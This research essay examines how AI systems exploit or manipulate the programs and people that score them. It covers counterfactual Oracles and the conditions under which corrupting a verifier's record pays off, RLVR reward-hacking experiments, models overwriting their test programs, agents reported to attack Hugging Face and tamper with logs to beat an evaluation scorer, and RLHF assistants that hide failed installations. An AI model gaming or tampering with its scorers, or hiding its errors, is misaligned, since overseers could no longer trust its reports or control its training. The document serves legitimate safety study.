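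In the startup example, the founder's chance is 40% without a forecast, and repeatedly correcting the forecast from there lowers it to 10%. In Heitzig's worked version, where the second condition fails, the set covers roughly 10% to 26% plus some scattered points up to 40%. It omits both optimistic forecasts, though either would have come true. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling forecast gives a range of 10% to 90%, which is too wide to help the founder much. The Oracle has no choice under either rule, but a person must decide which rule to use. The method also requires estimating how people would react to many answers they will never receive.

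Hudson asks for a forecast for each action that people might take. Once the action is fixed, the forecast no longer affects the outcome, but the Oracle can still influence which action people choose. Suppose one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. If the Oracle's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, an honest forecast averages −0.69 for the first action and −0.56 for the second. The Oracle can therefore raise its expected score by claiming that the first action has only a 20% chance of success, so that people take the second.

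Hudson proposes using two predictors and rewarding each with its own score minus the other's. Making the world more predictable then raises both scores equally and benefits neither. If both claim 20% for the first action, each receives 0. But if one honestly reports 50% instead, and people judge each action by its more favourable forecast, they choose the first action and the honest predictor receives 0.22 on average, so an agreement to lie is not stable. The main theorem assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities. In Hudson's small simulated environment, training with these scores prevented manipulation. When models had already learned to manipulate, it undid the behaviour faster and more thoroughly than removing the incentive did.

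## When an Oracle can influence the system that scores it

The counterfactual Oracle gets its score from an automated system in the rare episodes where nobody reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke say this design works "as long as the automated validation system is not vulnerable to manipulation". They limit the questions to ones the system can score correctly, but don't explain how to stop an answer from affecting the system that scores it.

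Arguments that the design is safe usually focus on whether the Oracle would manipulate people. According to *Contest*, the Oracle has no motivation to manipulate humans through its answer, and *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a causal diagram to reach a similar conclusion. Both claims are right, but the score comes from the erased episodes, where a program reads the answer instead of a person, and the claims don't cover that program.

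### The fact and the record

The Oracle paper defines the reward as $I_E\,S(F, o)$, but after an erasure the verifier actually pays $S(f, o)$, where $f$ is the value it has recorded for $F$. The argument for honest answers therefore needs two conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}(F \mid E, o) = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f = F \text{ for every answer } o$$

The first condition is that the answer doesn't change the fact. Erasure ensures this because nobody who could act on the answer sees it. The second condition is that the record matches the fact whatever the Oracle answered. Erasure doesn't help with this, since the verifier has to read the answer to score it.

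Proper scoring rules assume that neither the forecaster nor the person paying can influence the predicted event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, trace this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy and prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail without it. In an erasure, the assumption holds for the profit but may not hold for the record, which the scoring rule uses. The rules that Boeken and colleagues propose instead wouldn't solve this problem, because they reward forecasts that match the outcome that follows. If the Oracle answers 20 and thereby causes the verifier to record 20, it has forecast the record correctly.

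Training also doesn't show the Oracle whether to predict $f$ or $F$, because the two are the same number while the verifier works, and predicting either one earns the same score. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) point out in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people, and that no observation can refute this. To separate $f$ from $F$, the designers would need episodes where the record is wrong and the reward follows the fact, which requires somebody who knows the fact without relying on the verifier.

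### Error, manipulation and influence on the source

Suppose a company is equally likely to make a profit of 3 or a loss of 3, so the honest forecast is 0. The record can go wrong in several ways:

- **Verifier error.** The program drops minus signs and records 3 in both cases. The Oracle scores best by answering 3, although it has changed nothing.
- **Verifier manipulation.** Some answers change what the program records. For example, the program records 20 because the Oracle answered 20.
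- **Influence on the source.** The program copies its source faithfully, but the Oracle's answer has changed the figure there. This could happen if other software updates the source and has access to the stored answer.

Everitt and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their 2019 paper on reward tampering. Their example of tampering with a reward function's inputs is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver and can appear to have arrived without going anywhere. They note that the classification depends on which part of the world the designer treats as the reward function. A database on the verifier's own computer could count as part of the verifier or part of the source, and the Oracle's incentive would be the same either way.

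They also mention that an agent has some reason to keep its observations accurate when its reward function uses the same ones, because it needs the information itself. The Oracle lacks this reason. It has already answered by the time the verifier consults the source, and the episode ends with the score, so a false record does it no harm.

The difference between error and manipulation matters because designers can measure a fixed error and correct for it. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes methods that treat a verifier's mistakes as noise, with separate rates for accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, giving a reward of 1 for each answer it accepts and 0 for each it rejects. If the designer replaces each reward $r$ with $(r - 0.1)/0.7$, the average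 reward is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, as it would be with a perfect verifier.

But if the agent learns to make the verifier accept 60% of its wrong answers, a wrong answer earns 0.71 after the same correction. Old data wouldn't reveal this, because they contain no answers of the new kind. An agent can also raise the acceptance rate without altering the verifier, by favouring wrong answers that the verifier already tends to accept. That is still verifier error, and correcting the program would remove it.

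### When an attempt pays

How good must the Oracle's chances be before manipulation beats honesty? The calculation below is new and doesn't come from any of the papers. Under the quadratic rule, an honest answer loses the variance of $F$ on average, here called $v$. Suppose an attempt to control the record succeeds with probability $q$, in which case the record equals the answer and the Oracle loses nothing. If the attempt fails, the Oracle loses $L$ on average. The attempt pays when

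$$(1 - q)L < v$$

or equivalently when $q$ is above $1 - v/L$. A company whose profit will be 4 or 8 with equal probability has a variance of 4. If a failed attempt loses 100, manipulation pays only when it succeeds more than 96% of the time. If failure loses no more than honesty does, any chance of success is enough.

| Variance of the quantity, $v$ | Needed chance of success if failure loses 100 | If failure loses 25 |
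|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never pays | Never pays |
| 1 | Above 99% | Above 96% |
| 4 | Above 96% | Above 84% |
| 25 | Above 75% | Any chance |

For a given loss from failure, the most uncertain questions are therefore the most exposed to manipulation. Readers are also least able to recognise a false answer to these questions. Making erasures rarer doesn't help, because it reduces the expected losses from honesty and manipulation by the same factor.

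The loss from failure depends partly on the answer. If the verifier scores a failed attempt in the normal way, and the answer is a distance $d$ from the honest one, then $L = v + d^2$, so a nearly honest answer adds very little to the loss. With a variance of 4, an answer that is 10 away needs a 96% chance of success, one that is 1 away needs 20%, and one that is 0.1 away needs 0.25%.

Armstrong makes a similar point about human readers in *Simpler, cruder, virtual world AIs*, where he considers an AI that estimates a number and suspects that people might see it despite the erasure. Such an AI would manipulate them only through the least significant figures of its answer. He also describes an Oracle that is "naturally motivated to manipulate us" but does so only if manipulation is more likely to succeed than an honest answer. He expects a good set-up to prevent this.

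Whether a question with a certain answer is safe depends on the scoring rule. The alternative rule $2fo - o^2$ favours the same honest answers as the quadratic rule, but it gives $o^2$ to an Oracle that makes the record match its answer. Suppose a company is certain to earn 6 and the verifier accepts values up to 25. The honest answer scores 36, while answering 25 scores 625 if the manipulation succeeds and −325 if it fails. Manipulation therefore has the higher expected score if its chance of success is above 38%. Under the quadratic rule, manipulation could never improve the score, because the honest answer already receives the maximum of 0.

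Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that some output would lead people to release the Oracle. If we are equally pessimistic about the verifier, some output will always make the record match the answer. Then $q$ is 1, and manipulation raises the Oracle's expected reward on every question with any uncertainty.

### Comparison with the wristband

Like the wristband robot, the Oracle receives a reward that depends on a record it can help write. Once the robot gives everyone a wristband, the bands carry no information about age. Likewise, if the Oracle fully controls the record, every answer gets a perfect score under the quadratic rule, so its answers need not contain information about the profit.

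The robot doesn't need a software flaw, because handing out bands is part of its job. But its repaired reward has a safeguard that the Oracle lacks. Under the causal counterfactual, the human checks an attendee by examining an ID that the robot had no part in making, whereas the program that scores the Oracle after an erasure reads something the Oracle wrote.

Armstrong and colleagues say that the counterfactual Oracle can be considered a version of their method for making a learning process uninfluenceable. The comparison holds for the people who might read the Oracle's answer, but not for the verifier. In terms of their envelope example, the verifier fills in the envelope after the Oracle has answered, with access to its answer.

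To apply their method to the record as well, the designer would reward the Oracle according to what the verifier would have recorded if the answer had been blank. In practice, one program can record $f$ without access to the answer, and another can compare that record with the answer. This prevents the answer from changing the record directly, but it doesn't correct errors in the record.

### Simple checkers and short answers

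Two separate programs work well for numerical questions, where the comparison is only a subtraction and a multiplication. If the answer is an essay, the verifier has to interpret it, which exposes the part that produces the score to whatever the Oracle writes.

Restricting the format makes the verifier easier to test. If the Oracle may answer only with a whole number from 0 to 25, the designers can run the verifier on the same test data with all 26 answers and check that the record never changes. The restriction also rules out answers very close to the honest one, which lose little if an attempt to change the record fails. When the honest answer is 6 and the variance is 4, any other answer is at least 1 away, so an attempt must have a success rate above 20% to improve the expected score. But the tests cover only the data and conditions the designers tried, and many useful questions don't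 have a short numerical answer.

In the abstract of a 2016 draft, Armstrong lists a "Verified Selective Agent" among three Oracle designs and claims that it and the counterfactual design are robust to slightly imperfect implementation. His post *Confirmed Selective Oracle* describes a similarly named design, in which the Oracle picks one of 1,000 stocks and people give it that stock's rank by growth a year later. The Oracle's only objective is to minimize this number, so nobody has to define truth.

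Armstrong calls that goal "very unsafe". He therefore requires that the Oracle be physically contained, ask no clarifying questions, and be perfectly reset between runs. He also warns that the Oracle will choose a permitted answer if it would lead to the Oracle's release. A short list of permitted answers limits what the Oracle can do through its answer, but its objective is still the number it receives, whether or not that number is the stock's real rank.

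*How to Avoid Debate* studies protocols for a stricter kind of checking, in which one powerful AI formally proves to a weaker verifier that it has carried out a complicated computation correctly. Earlier protocols don't work when the computation consults an outside source, such as human judgement or the web. The paper's protocols work when the result stays the same even if a small fraction of the source's replies are wrong, or when the source's replies are given by a low-degree polynomial.

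For example, 100 false entries can't reverse a majority of 700 to 300 among 1,000 records. But when the answer depends on a single entry, such as one company's profit, one false entry can make it wrong, and a proof that the verifier used the entry correctly wouldn't show that the entry is true.

### Independent sources

More data helps only if the designer can assume something about where the errors are. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a house robot that gets the maximum reward reading in the shower, where water short-circuits its sensor. The robot can't tell whether the shower is really that good or the reading is false. If it bakes cakes instead, it can't rule out that the reward for cakes is the false one.

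The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror image, in which good states are bad and the sensor errors are reversed to match. The two worlds produce identical observations, so whatever a policy gains in one, it loses in the other. If the designer rules out no possible worlds, every policy's worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The positive results assume that some states are certainly free of corruption and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt.

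For the Oracle, the equivalent assumption is that it cannot influence some of the verifier's sources. Suppose the verifier consults three sources and records the middle value. If the Oracle can influence only one source and the other two are accurate, the record is correct. If it has an independent 10% chance of altering each source, it controls at least two, and therefore the record, only 2.8% of the time. With a 97% chance for each source, it controls the record 99.7% of the time, because it needs only two of the three.

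Requiring all three sources to agree lowers the figure to 91%, below the 96% threshold in the earlier example. However, honest sources sometimes disagree too, so the verifier needs a way to handle episodes in which they do. It shouldn't simply cancel the score, because that would give a reward of 0, the best possible result under the quadratic rule, and the Oracle would gain by making the sources disagree.

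All these figures assume that success with one source doesn't make success with the others more likely. That assumption fails if, for example, three newspapers copy the same agency report, because they are then effectively one source.

### Penalties for detected attempts

A penalty for attempted manipulation increases the loss from failed attempts but not from successful ones, since an Oracle that controls the record presumably avoids the penalty too. False alarms also limit the penalty's effect. Suppose the verifier detects every failed attempt but wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. In the example with a variance of 4 and a loss of 100, a larger penalty raises the required success rate from 96% towards 99%, but never above it, because the penalty also increases the expected loss from honest answers.

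Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies fines for a forecaster whose announcement influences the event being forecast. The forecaster is fined if an audit catches a lie, and audits are more likely to catch large lies than small ones. Chan proves that under any strictly proper scoring rule, no fine makes exact honesty the best strategy unless the true probability is 0, 1/2 or 1. The gain from a very small lie is proportional to its size, but the chance of detection shrinks much faster as the lie gets smaller.

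Suppose an event has a true probability of 80%, which moves halfway towards whatever the forecaster announces, and the chance of detecting a lie is the square of the gap between the announcement and 80%. Chan's formula for the quadratic rule gives a best announcement of 95% with a fine of 1, 81.5% with a fine of 10 and 80.15% with a fine of 100. Large fines make the lie small but don't eliminate it.

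Chan finds that a fixed payment combined with audits makes honesty optimal, but doubts that anyone can impose an audit cost on an algorithm. An Oracle trained by reward could at least receive a negative score. Chan's other reservation is harder to answer: the audit requires some knowledge of the true probability, and a false forecast may look as plausible as an honest one.

People could also act as auditors. If erasures happen 1% of the time, people will read 99 out of 100 answers that were meant to influence the verifier. They may notice something odd, but the Oracle's reward in those episodes is 0 whatever they find. If the designers subtracted points for suspicious answers, the reward would again depend on how readers react, and the Oracle would have a reason to influence them. The designers can still use the readers' findings to repair the verifier, and an Oracle that cares only about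 the current episode has no reason to prevent that.

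## What trained models do with faulty verifiers

Developers already train language models against automatic scorers. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a model answers a problem and a program checks the answer, for example by comparing a number with an answer key or running code against tests. The result of the check is the reward.

In the usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model gives several answers to the same problem, and training makes the better-scoring ones more probable. If $G$ answers receive rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$, the *advantage* of answer $i$ is

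$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the verifier accepts two answers out of eight and gives each a reward of 1. The mean is 0.25, so the accepted answers lie 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. If the verifier accepts all eight, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. A wrong answer that the verifier accepts has the same advantage as a right one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, note that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

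A rising reward can mean that the model is improving or that it has found a fault in the verifier. To tell which, researchers need a second, more reliable score that is not used in training.

### When random mistakes do little harm

Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. If its mistakes are otherwise random, a right answer earns more than a wrong one by an average of

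$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

The verifier in the earlier example accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, so $J$ is 0.7. Training against it still favours right answers, but progress is slower than with a perfect verifier. At $J = 0$ the reward carries no information about whether an answer is right, and below zero the reward favours wrong answers.

In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes $J$ only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a set of maths problems, compared with 75.85% under correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, although the formula predicts only slower learning. In another study, reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of the groups of answers lowered the best score by less than 2 points, while reversing the rewards on 10% of individual answers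 lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

Random noise is thus nearly harmless in some set-ups, as long as $J$ is well above zero and training lasts long enough to make up for the slower learning. The amount of noise a model can tolerate varies a lot. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in the review that train a model use one from the Qwen family.

### Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger

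The formula is no longer reliable when the verifier's mistakes depend on something the model can put in its answer. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted such faults in verifiers for simple arithmetic problems. Gupta and Joshi report the results. When the verifier accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", the model ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% with a sound verifier. When it accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A third trigger worked only half the time, and the model didn't exploit it.

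The damage depended on how much the trigger raised the reward and how often the model produced it before training. A word that always earns the reward earns more on average than an honest attempt that sometimes fails, but training can only reinforce the word if the model happens to use it. Egashira and colleagues conclude that neither the overall error rate nor $J$ predicts what will happen. They chose the faults by hand, and a real verifier may have several at once.

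Language models used as verifiers have such faults without anyone planting them. A model trained against one such verifier learned to produce the words "Thought Process:" in 94.26% of its outputs. With another verifier, 5 of 10 training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

### A checker that reads only two digits

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) asked a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace a sequence of digits according to rules. An answer is correct only if every digit is right, but the verifier checks only the last two. Each prompt includes a hint that ends with the correct two digits but is wrong earlier in the sequence, so a model that copies the hint passes.

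Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier accepts and 40% that it rejects. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. If $p$ is the share of answers accepted and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the share of correct answers is

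$$p_G = p\,(1 - q)$$

so $q$ had reached about 98%.

Moya and colleagues identify two reasons why training can favour a copied hint over a correct answer, even though the verifier gives both the same reward. First, if copies already make up a large share of the accepted answers, they also make up a large share of what training reinforces. Second, because all the answers depend on the same weights, a change that makes correct answers more probable than rejected ones may make copies even more probable.

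The outcome depends heavily on how many of the accepted answers are wrong at the start. In a simpler simulation, correctness rose throughout when 10% were wrong, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell from the beginning when half were wrong. The digit experiment started from demonstrations in which half the acceptable answers were wrong. It shows how far reward and correctness can diverge, but it provides little evidence of how often they do, because the researchers supplied the hint and taught the model to copy it.

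Moya and colleagues prove that a developer can't discover the problem from the verifier's verdicts alone. Two tasks can have the same verifier even though every accepted answer is correct in one and some accepted answers are wrong in the other. The model trains on the verdicts, which are the same in both tasks, so the training records are also the same and no monitoring program can tell the tasks apart. The proof resembles the earlier one about mirror-image worlds with a faulty reward sensor.

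Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers for full correctness. Training then also pushes the model away from the errors the audits find, after removing any part of that push that would slow the rise in acceptance. The model's answers were correct 97.2% of the time when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% when a quarter were. The audits probably worked so well at low coverage because the errors were much alike, so catching some taught the model to avoid the rest, and because the auditors never made a mistake.

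### Seven faulty verifiers and an exact one

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) compares several verifier faults on one task. A set of rules decides whether an AI agent may carry out an action, based on ten features such as the tool and the user's role. A 4-billion-parameter model must explain each decision by naming the features that led to it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can calculate exactly which features mattered. The true score rewards naming those features and penalizes naming others.

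The researchers trained the model for 150 steps against each verifier while the exact program scored every output. The model started with a true score of 0.731 on rules it hadn't trained on. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

| Verifier used in training | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact program (the control) | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Works from an outdated set of rules, with one missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
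| Language model reads which features the explanation names | 0.865 |
| Can't distinguish some related features | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Misreads each feature with probability 5% | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature with probability 15% | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature with probability 30% | 0.641 |
| Checks only whether the decision is right | 0.714 |
| Checks that relevant features are named, ignores irrelevant ones | 0.692 |
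| Checks whether the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |

With the last verifier, naming more features never lowers the reward, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one run, the number of features it named rose from about five to nearly nine, and one late explanation named eight when three had determined the outcome. On new cases in the first run, the faulty verifier scored the model at 0.940, but the model's true score was 0.667.

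The verifier that checks only the decision failed differently. The model almost always got the decision right, so all its answers earned the same reward. It learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps, though a developer would have seen a perfect score throughout.

The verifiers that misread features 15% or 30% of the time left the true score about as low as padding did, while a 5% rate did little harm. A 15% chance of misreading each of ten features affects about 80% of explanations, which helps explain the damage at that rate. But the two noisier verifiers also gave low scores, so a developer would have noticed that something was wrong.

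The outdated rules, by contrast, did no measurable harm, even though the verifier using them gave scores of only 0.619 and 0.458 at the end of training. The scores were inaccurate measures of quality, but the better of two explanations usually scored higher, and GRPO learns mainly from such comparisons.

This suggests that a developer can test a verifier before training by measuring how often it prefers the worse of two prepared explanations. The verifier that checks only the decision did so 50.4% of the time, no better than chance, and the one that the model exploited by padding did so 20.8% of the time. This rate, together with whether a verifier scores too generously or too strictly and how often its rewards are all the same, indicated which kind of failure would follow. Arunkumar and colleagues found that generous verifiers did more damage than strict ones with the same rate of wrong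 preferences.

The size of the damage didn't replicate. In the original runs, the padding verifier lowered the final true score by 0.218 compared with the control. In ten runs with different software and settings, the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, and in three of them it was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers tested several explanations, but none accounts for the difference. A second model, Phi-3.5-mini, barely exploited the fault when it started with a true score of 0.672 but lost 0.087 when it started at 0.764, so a model may need some skill at the task before it can exploit the fault.

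### Leaky tests that did almost no harm

The faults so far were planted or built for the experiment. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied a fault in MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems that developers train on. MBPP has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them. An extended version has about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 problems, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and the extra tests in five others. Everything else was the same, and Zhang preregistered the main comparison.

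The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward. On new problems, where both groups were scored with the extra tests, they did only 0.20 points worse. The statistical upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set beforehand. Both groups had improved over the untrained model.

The verifier did leak, meaning that it rewarded some wrong programs. On the problems with the worst leaks, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. The extra tests also have faults, so some programs that failed them were correct, but an audit of all 2,821 such programs found that about 48% were definitely wrong. Zhang could also predict which problems would leak by sampling 16 programs per problem from the untrained model.

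But the models didn't learn to exploit the leak. The share of wrong programs among the rewarded ones was about the same at the start of training as at the end, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes. On the problem that leaked most persistently, all 55 wrong programs were different. The digit task may have turned out differently because copying the hint works on every prompt, so each success reinforces the same habit, whereas a program with a particular bug is of little use on the next problem.

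The result held in two other small models, but it doesn't rule out harm in larger models or longer runs. There may be a small effect even here, since the models trained on the original tests did 1.60 points worse on new problems of the leaky kind. But Zhang found this only after looking at the data, and it didn't replicate cleanly.

### A list in place of a rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a fault that does let a model be rewarded for exploiting it on every puzzle. Each puzzle describes several trains, some heading east and some west, and the model must find a rule that separates them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier checks whether the answer gives each train the right direction, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any rule.

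To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and checked the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names doesn't. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Olmo 3, all trained with RLVR, sometimes gave lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. The models gave 40 lists in the easier half of the difficulty levels and 458 in the harder half. GPT-5-mini gave none at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

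These models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so the comparison is only suggestive. A training experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained two copies of one model with the Olmo 3 method, one against the original verifier and one against a verifier that renames the trains. Only the copy trained against the original verifier learned to give lists. According to Gupta and Joshi, that copy's reward and true score began to diverge at about step 250 and were 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale by step 500.

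The model wrote some of the lists as rules, for example "a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1". Helff and colleagues suspect that training encouraged the model to conceal the shortcut. But the answer had to be a rule, so the model may just have been following the required format.

### Changing the scorer

In all these results, the models exploited errors in the verifiers without altering them. Manipulation requires access to the scorer, its inputs or its records, and fewer experiments have studied it during training.

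Gupta and Joshi review two experiments in which models tampered with their evaluators. In the first, by Khalifa and colleagues, the model could overwrite the program that tested its answers. Two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone. Of six models that had first imitated example solutions, 1.2% of which contained such cheating, two began cheating within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. In the second experiment, a model called Phi-4-mini tried to tamper with its evaluator, failed, and went back to honest answers for a while. It ended up tampering in 99.9% of its attempts, while solving 1.2% of the programming problems. This pattern was most common when rewards for honest answers were scarce.

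A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, describes the attack as an offshoot of efforts to make the scorer accept cheating, including attempts to tamper with logs.

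That is attempted manipulation outside any controlled experiment. The account of the motive relies on what the agents wrote, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. The incident also can't show which part of the agents' training led to the behaviour.

Cheating can make a score almost meaningless even when the evaluators know about it. METR (2026) tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

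| How METR counts attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

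### Does a trained model pursue its reward?

The theory of the wristband robot and the Oracle concerns which policy has the highest expected reward. Training only adjusts a network so that outputs like the rewarded ones become more likely, and the resulting network need not represent the reward at all.

Suppose a network that receives no input is trained to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. It learns to choose left, and if the levers are swapped after training ends, it will go on choosing left forever. A second network, with a memory of its recent rewards and training through many swaps, can learn to change levers after a few failures, with no further training. The same training algorithm can therefore produce either a habit that the reward selected or a network that tracks the reward and responds to it.

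Moya and colleagues' model could be of the first kind, because it only has to copy hints to score 99.4% and needs no information about the verifier or about which digits count. Zhang's models fit the theory even less well, since they kept collecting reward for old mistakes without learning to make more of them. GPT-5-mini's behaviour is harder to interpret. It gave more lists at higher reasoning effort, which could mean that it works out what will pass, or that it falls back on a list when a long search for a rule fails. The agents in the Hugging Face incident are the clearest evidence that some trained systems represent the process that scores them, because they set out to investigate it.

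An experiment by Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, shows that a trained model can also miss the policy that pays best. Their model has to say whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. If it doesn't follow, the honest answer is to say so and list everything that does, which earns $r$ points if a checker accepts the list. The model can also bluff by claiming without proof that the conclusion follows, which always earns $b$. If $p$ is the share of the model's lists that the checker accepts, honesty earns more on average when

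$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

In one version, $p$ started at 0.66 and the researchers set the ratio at 0.92. An accepted honest answer therefore earned about 1.39 points for every point a bluff earned, and honest answers overall averaged 0.92. None of the three runs ended mostly honest. But when the researchers first trained the model with a reward that gave nothing for bluffs, $p$ rose to 0.77, which brought the average for an honest answer under the original rewards to about 1.07. When they then switched to those rewards, the model stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs.

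A maximiser that foresaw its own improvement would choose honesty in both cases. The trained model's behaviour depended on the order of its training, because in the first case bluffing replaced honest attempts before they had improved enough to be worthwhile. In an easier version of the task, the researchers could still read the right answer from the internal activity of a model that had ended up bluffing. Training had changed the model's answers without erasing that information, although this doesn't prove that the model used it.

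The indifference methods discussed earlier remove the extra reward for an unwanted action. That is enough for an ideal maximiser, but the models that had imitated examples of cheating acquired the tendency before any reward encouraged it. If a trained robot already had a habit of giving everyone a wristband, a reward that neither encouraged nor penalised the habit wouldn't remove it.

Trained models also differ from ideal maximisers in which faults they find. Giving out a band is one of the robot's three options, so it will try this in its first few episodes and training can reinforce it at once. An Oracle's message that changes the verifier's record may be extremely rare. If it appears once in a million answers and the Oracle trains on 500 erased episodes, the chance that training ever rewards it is about 0.05%. An ideal maximiser would send the message anyway, and so might a trained model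 that could work out what to write from a description of the verifier.

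## Human judges who cannot see the fact that matters

A person scoring an AI's work can miss as much as a faulty program does. Suppose a supervisor trains the wristband robot by comparing recordings that show only bands and drinks. The supervisor values a drink for an adult at +1 and one for a minor at −1, and believes that 90% of people with bands are adults, compared with 10% of people without. To the supervisor, a drink then seems worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points if the person has a band and −0.8 if not.

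A second supervisor doesn't care about age and values drinks at +0.8 for people with bands and −0.8 for people without. Both supervisors would make the same choices between recordings, so no number of comparisons can show which of them made the choices. Under ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the robot learns that drinks for people with bands are worth 0.8, so it again gives everyone a band. The average drink is then worth about 0, but it still looks like 0.8 to a supervisor whose beliefs haven't changed.

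### How good a policy looks

Lang and colleagues, who described the assistant that hides error messages, work out the general case. Let $G(s)$ be the true total reward for a sequence of states $s$, and let $o(s)$ be what the rater observes of it. The rater then assigns a probability $B(s' \mid o(s))$ to each sequence $s'$ that might have happened. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF learns the following function, up to an added constant:

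$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s')$$

This is how good the sequence looks to the rater. Let $J$ be a policy's true average reward and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its apparent average. They differ by the rater's mistakes:

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

where $E^+$ is the average overestimate and $E^-$ the average underestimate.

Suppose RLHF selects a policy that looks better to the rater than the optimal policy but is actually worse. The rater's overestimation minus underestimation, $E^+ - E^-$, must then be larger for the selected policy, so the rater either overestimates it more or underestimates it less. Lang and colleagues call the first case *deceptive inflation*, in which a policy looks better while the overestimate grows. They call the second *overjustification*, in which a policy corrects an underestimate at the expense of true reward. For example, a doctoral student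 might spend the whole weekly meeting on last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

### A failed installation that nobody sees

In the main example, the assistant first installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point. It may then try to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. Success earns another 10 points, a visible failure loses 5, and a hidden failure loses 6 because the user dislikes concealment. The rater sees only a log. If the log shows only the driver installation, the rater cannot tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failed attempt to install CUDA.

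The table shows two settings. In the first, the CUDA installation works half the time, and a rater who sees a log with only the drivers thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely. In the second, it works one time in ten, and the rater thinks a hidden failure is 90% likely.

| Policy | First setting: true average | First setting: apparent average | Second setting: true average | Second setting: apparent average |
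|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install the drivers and stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

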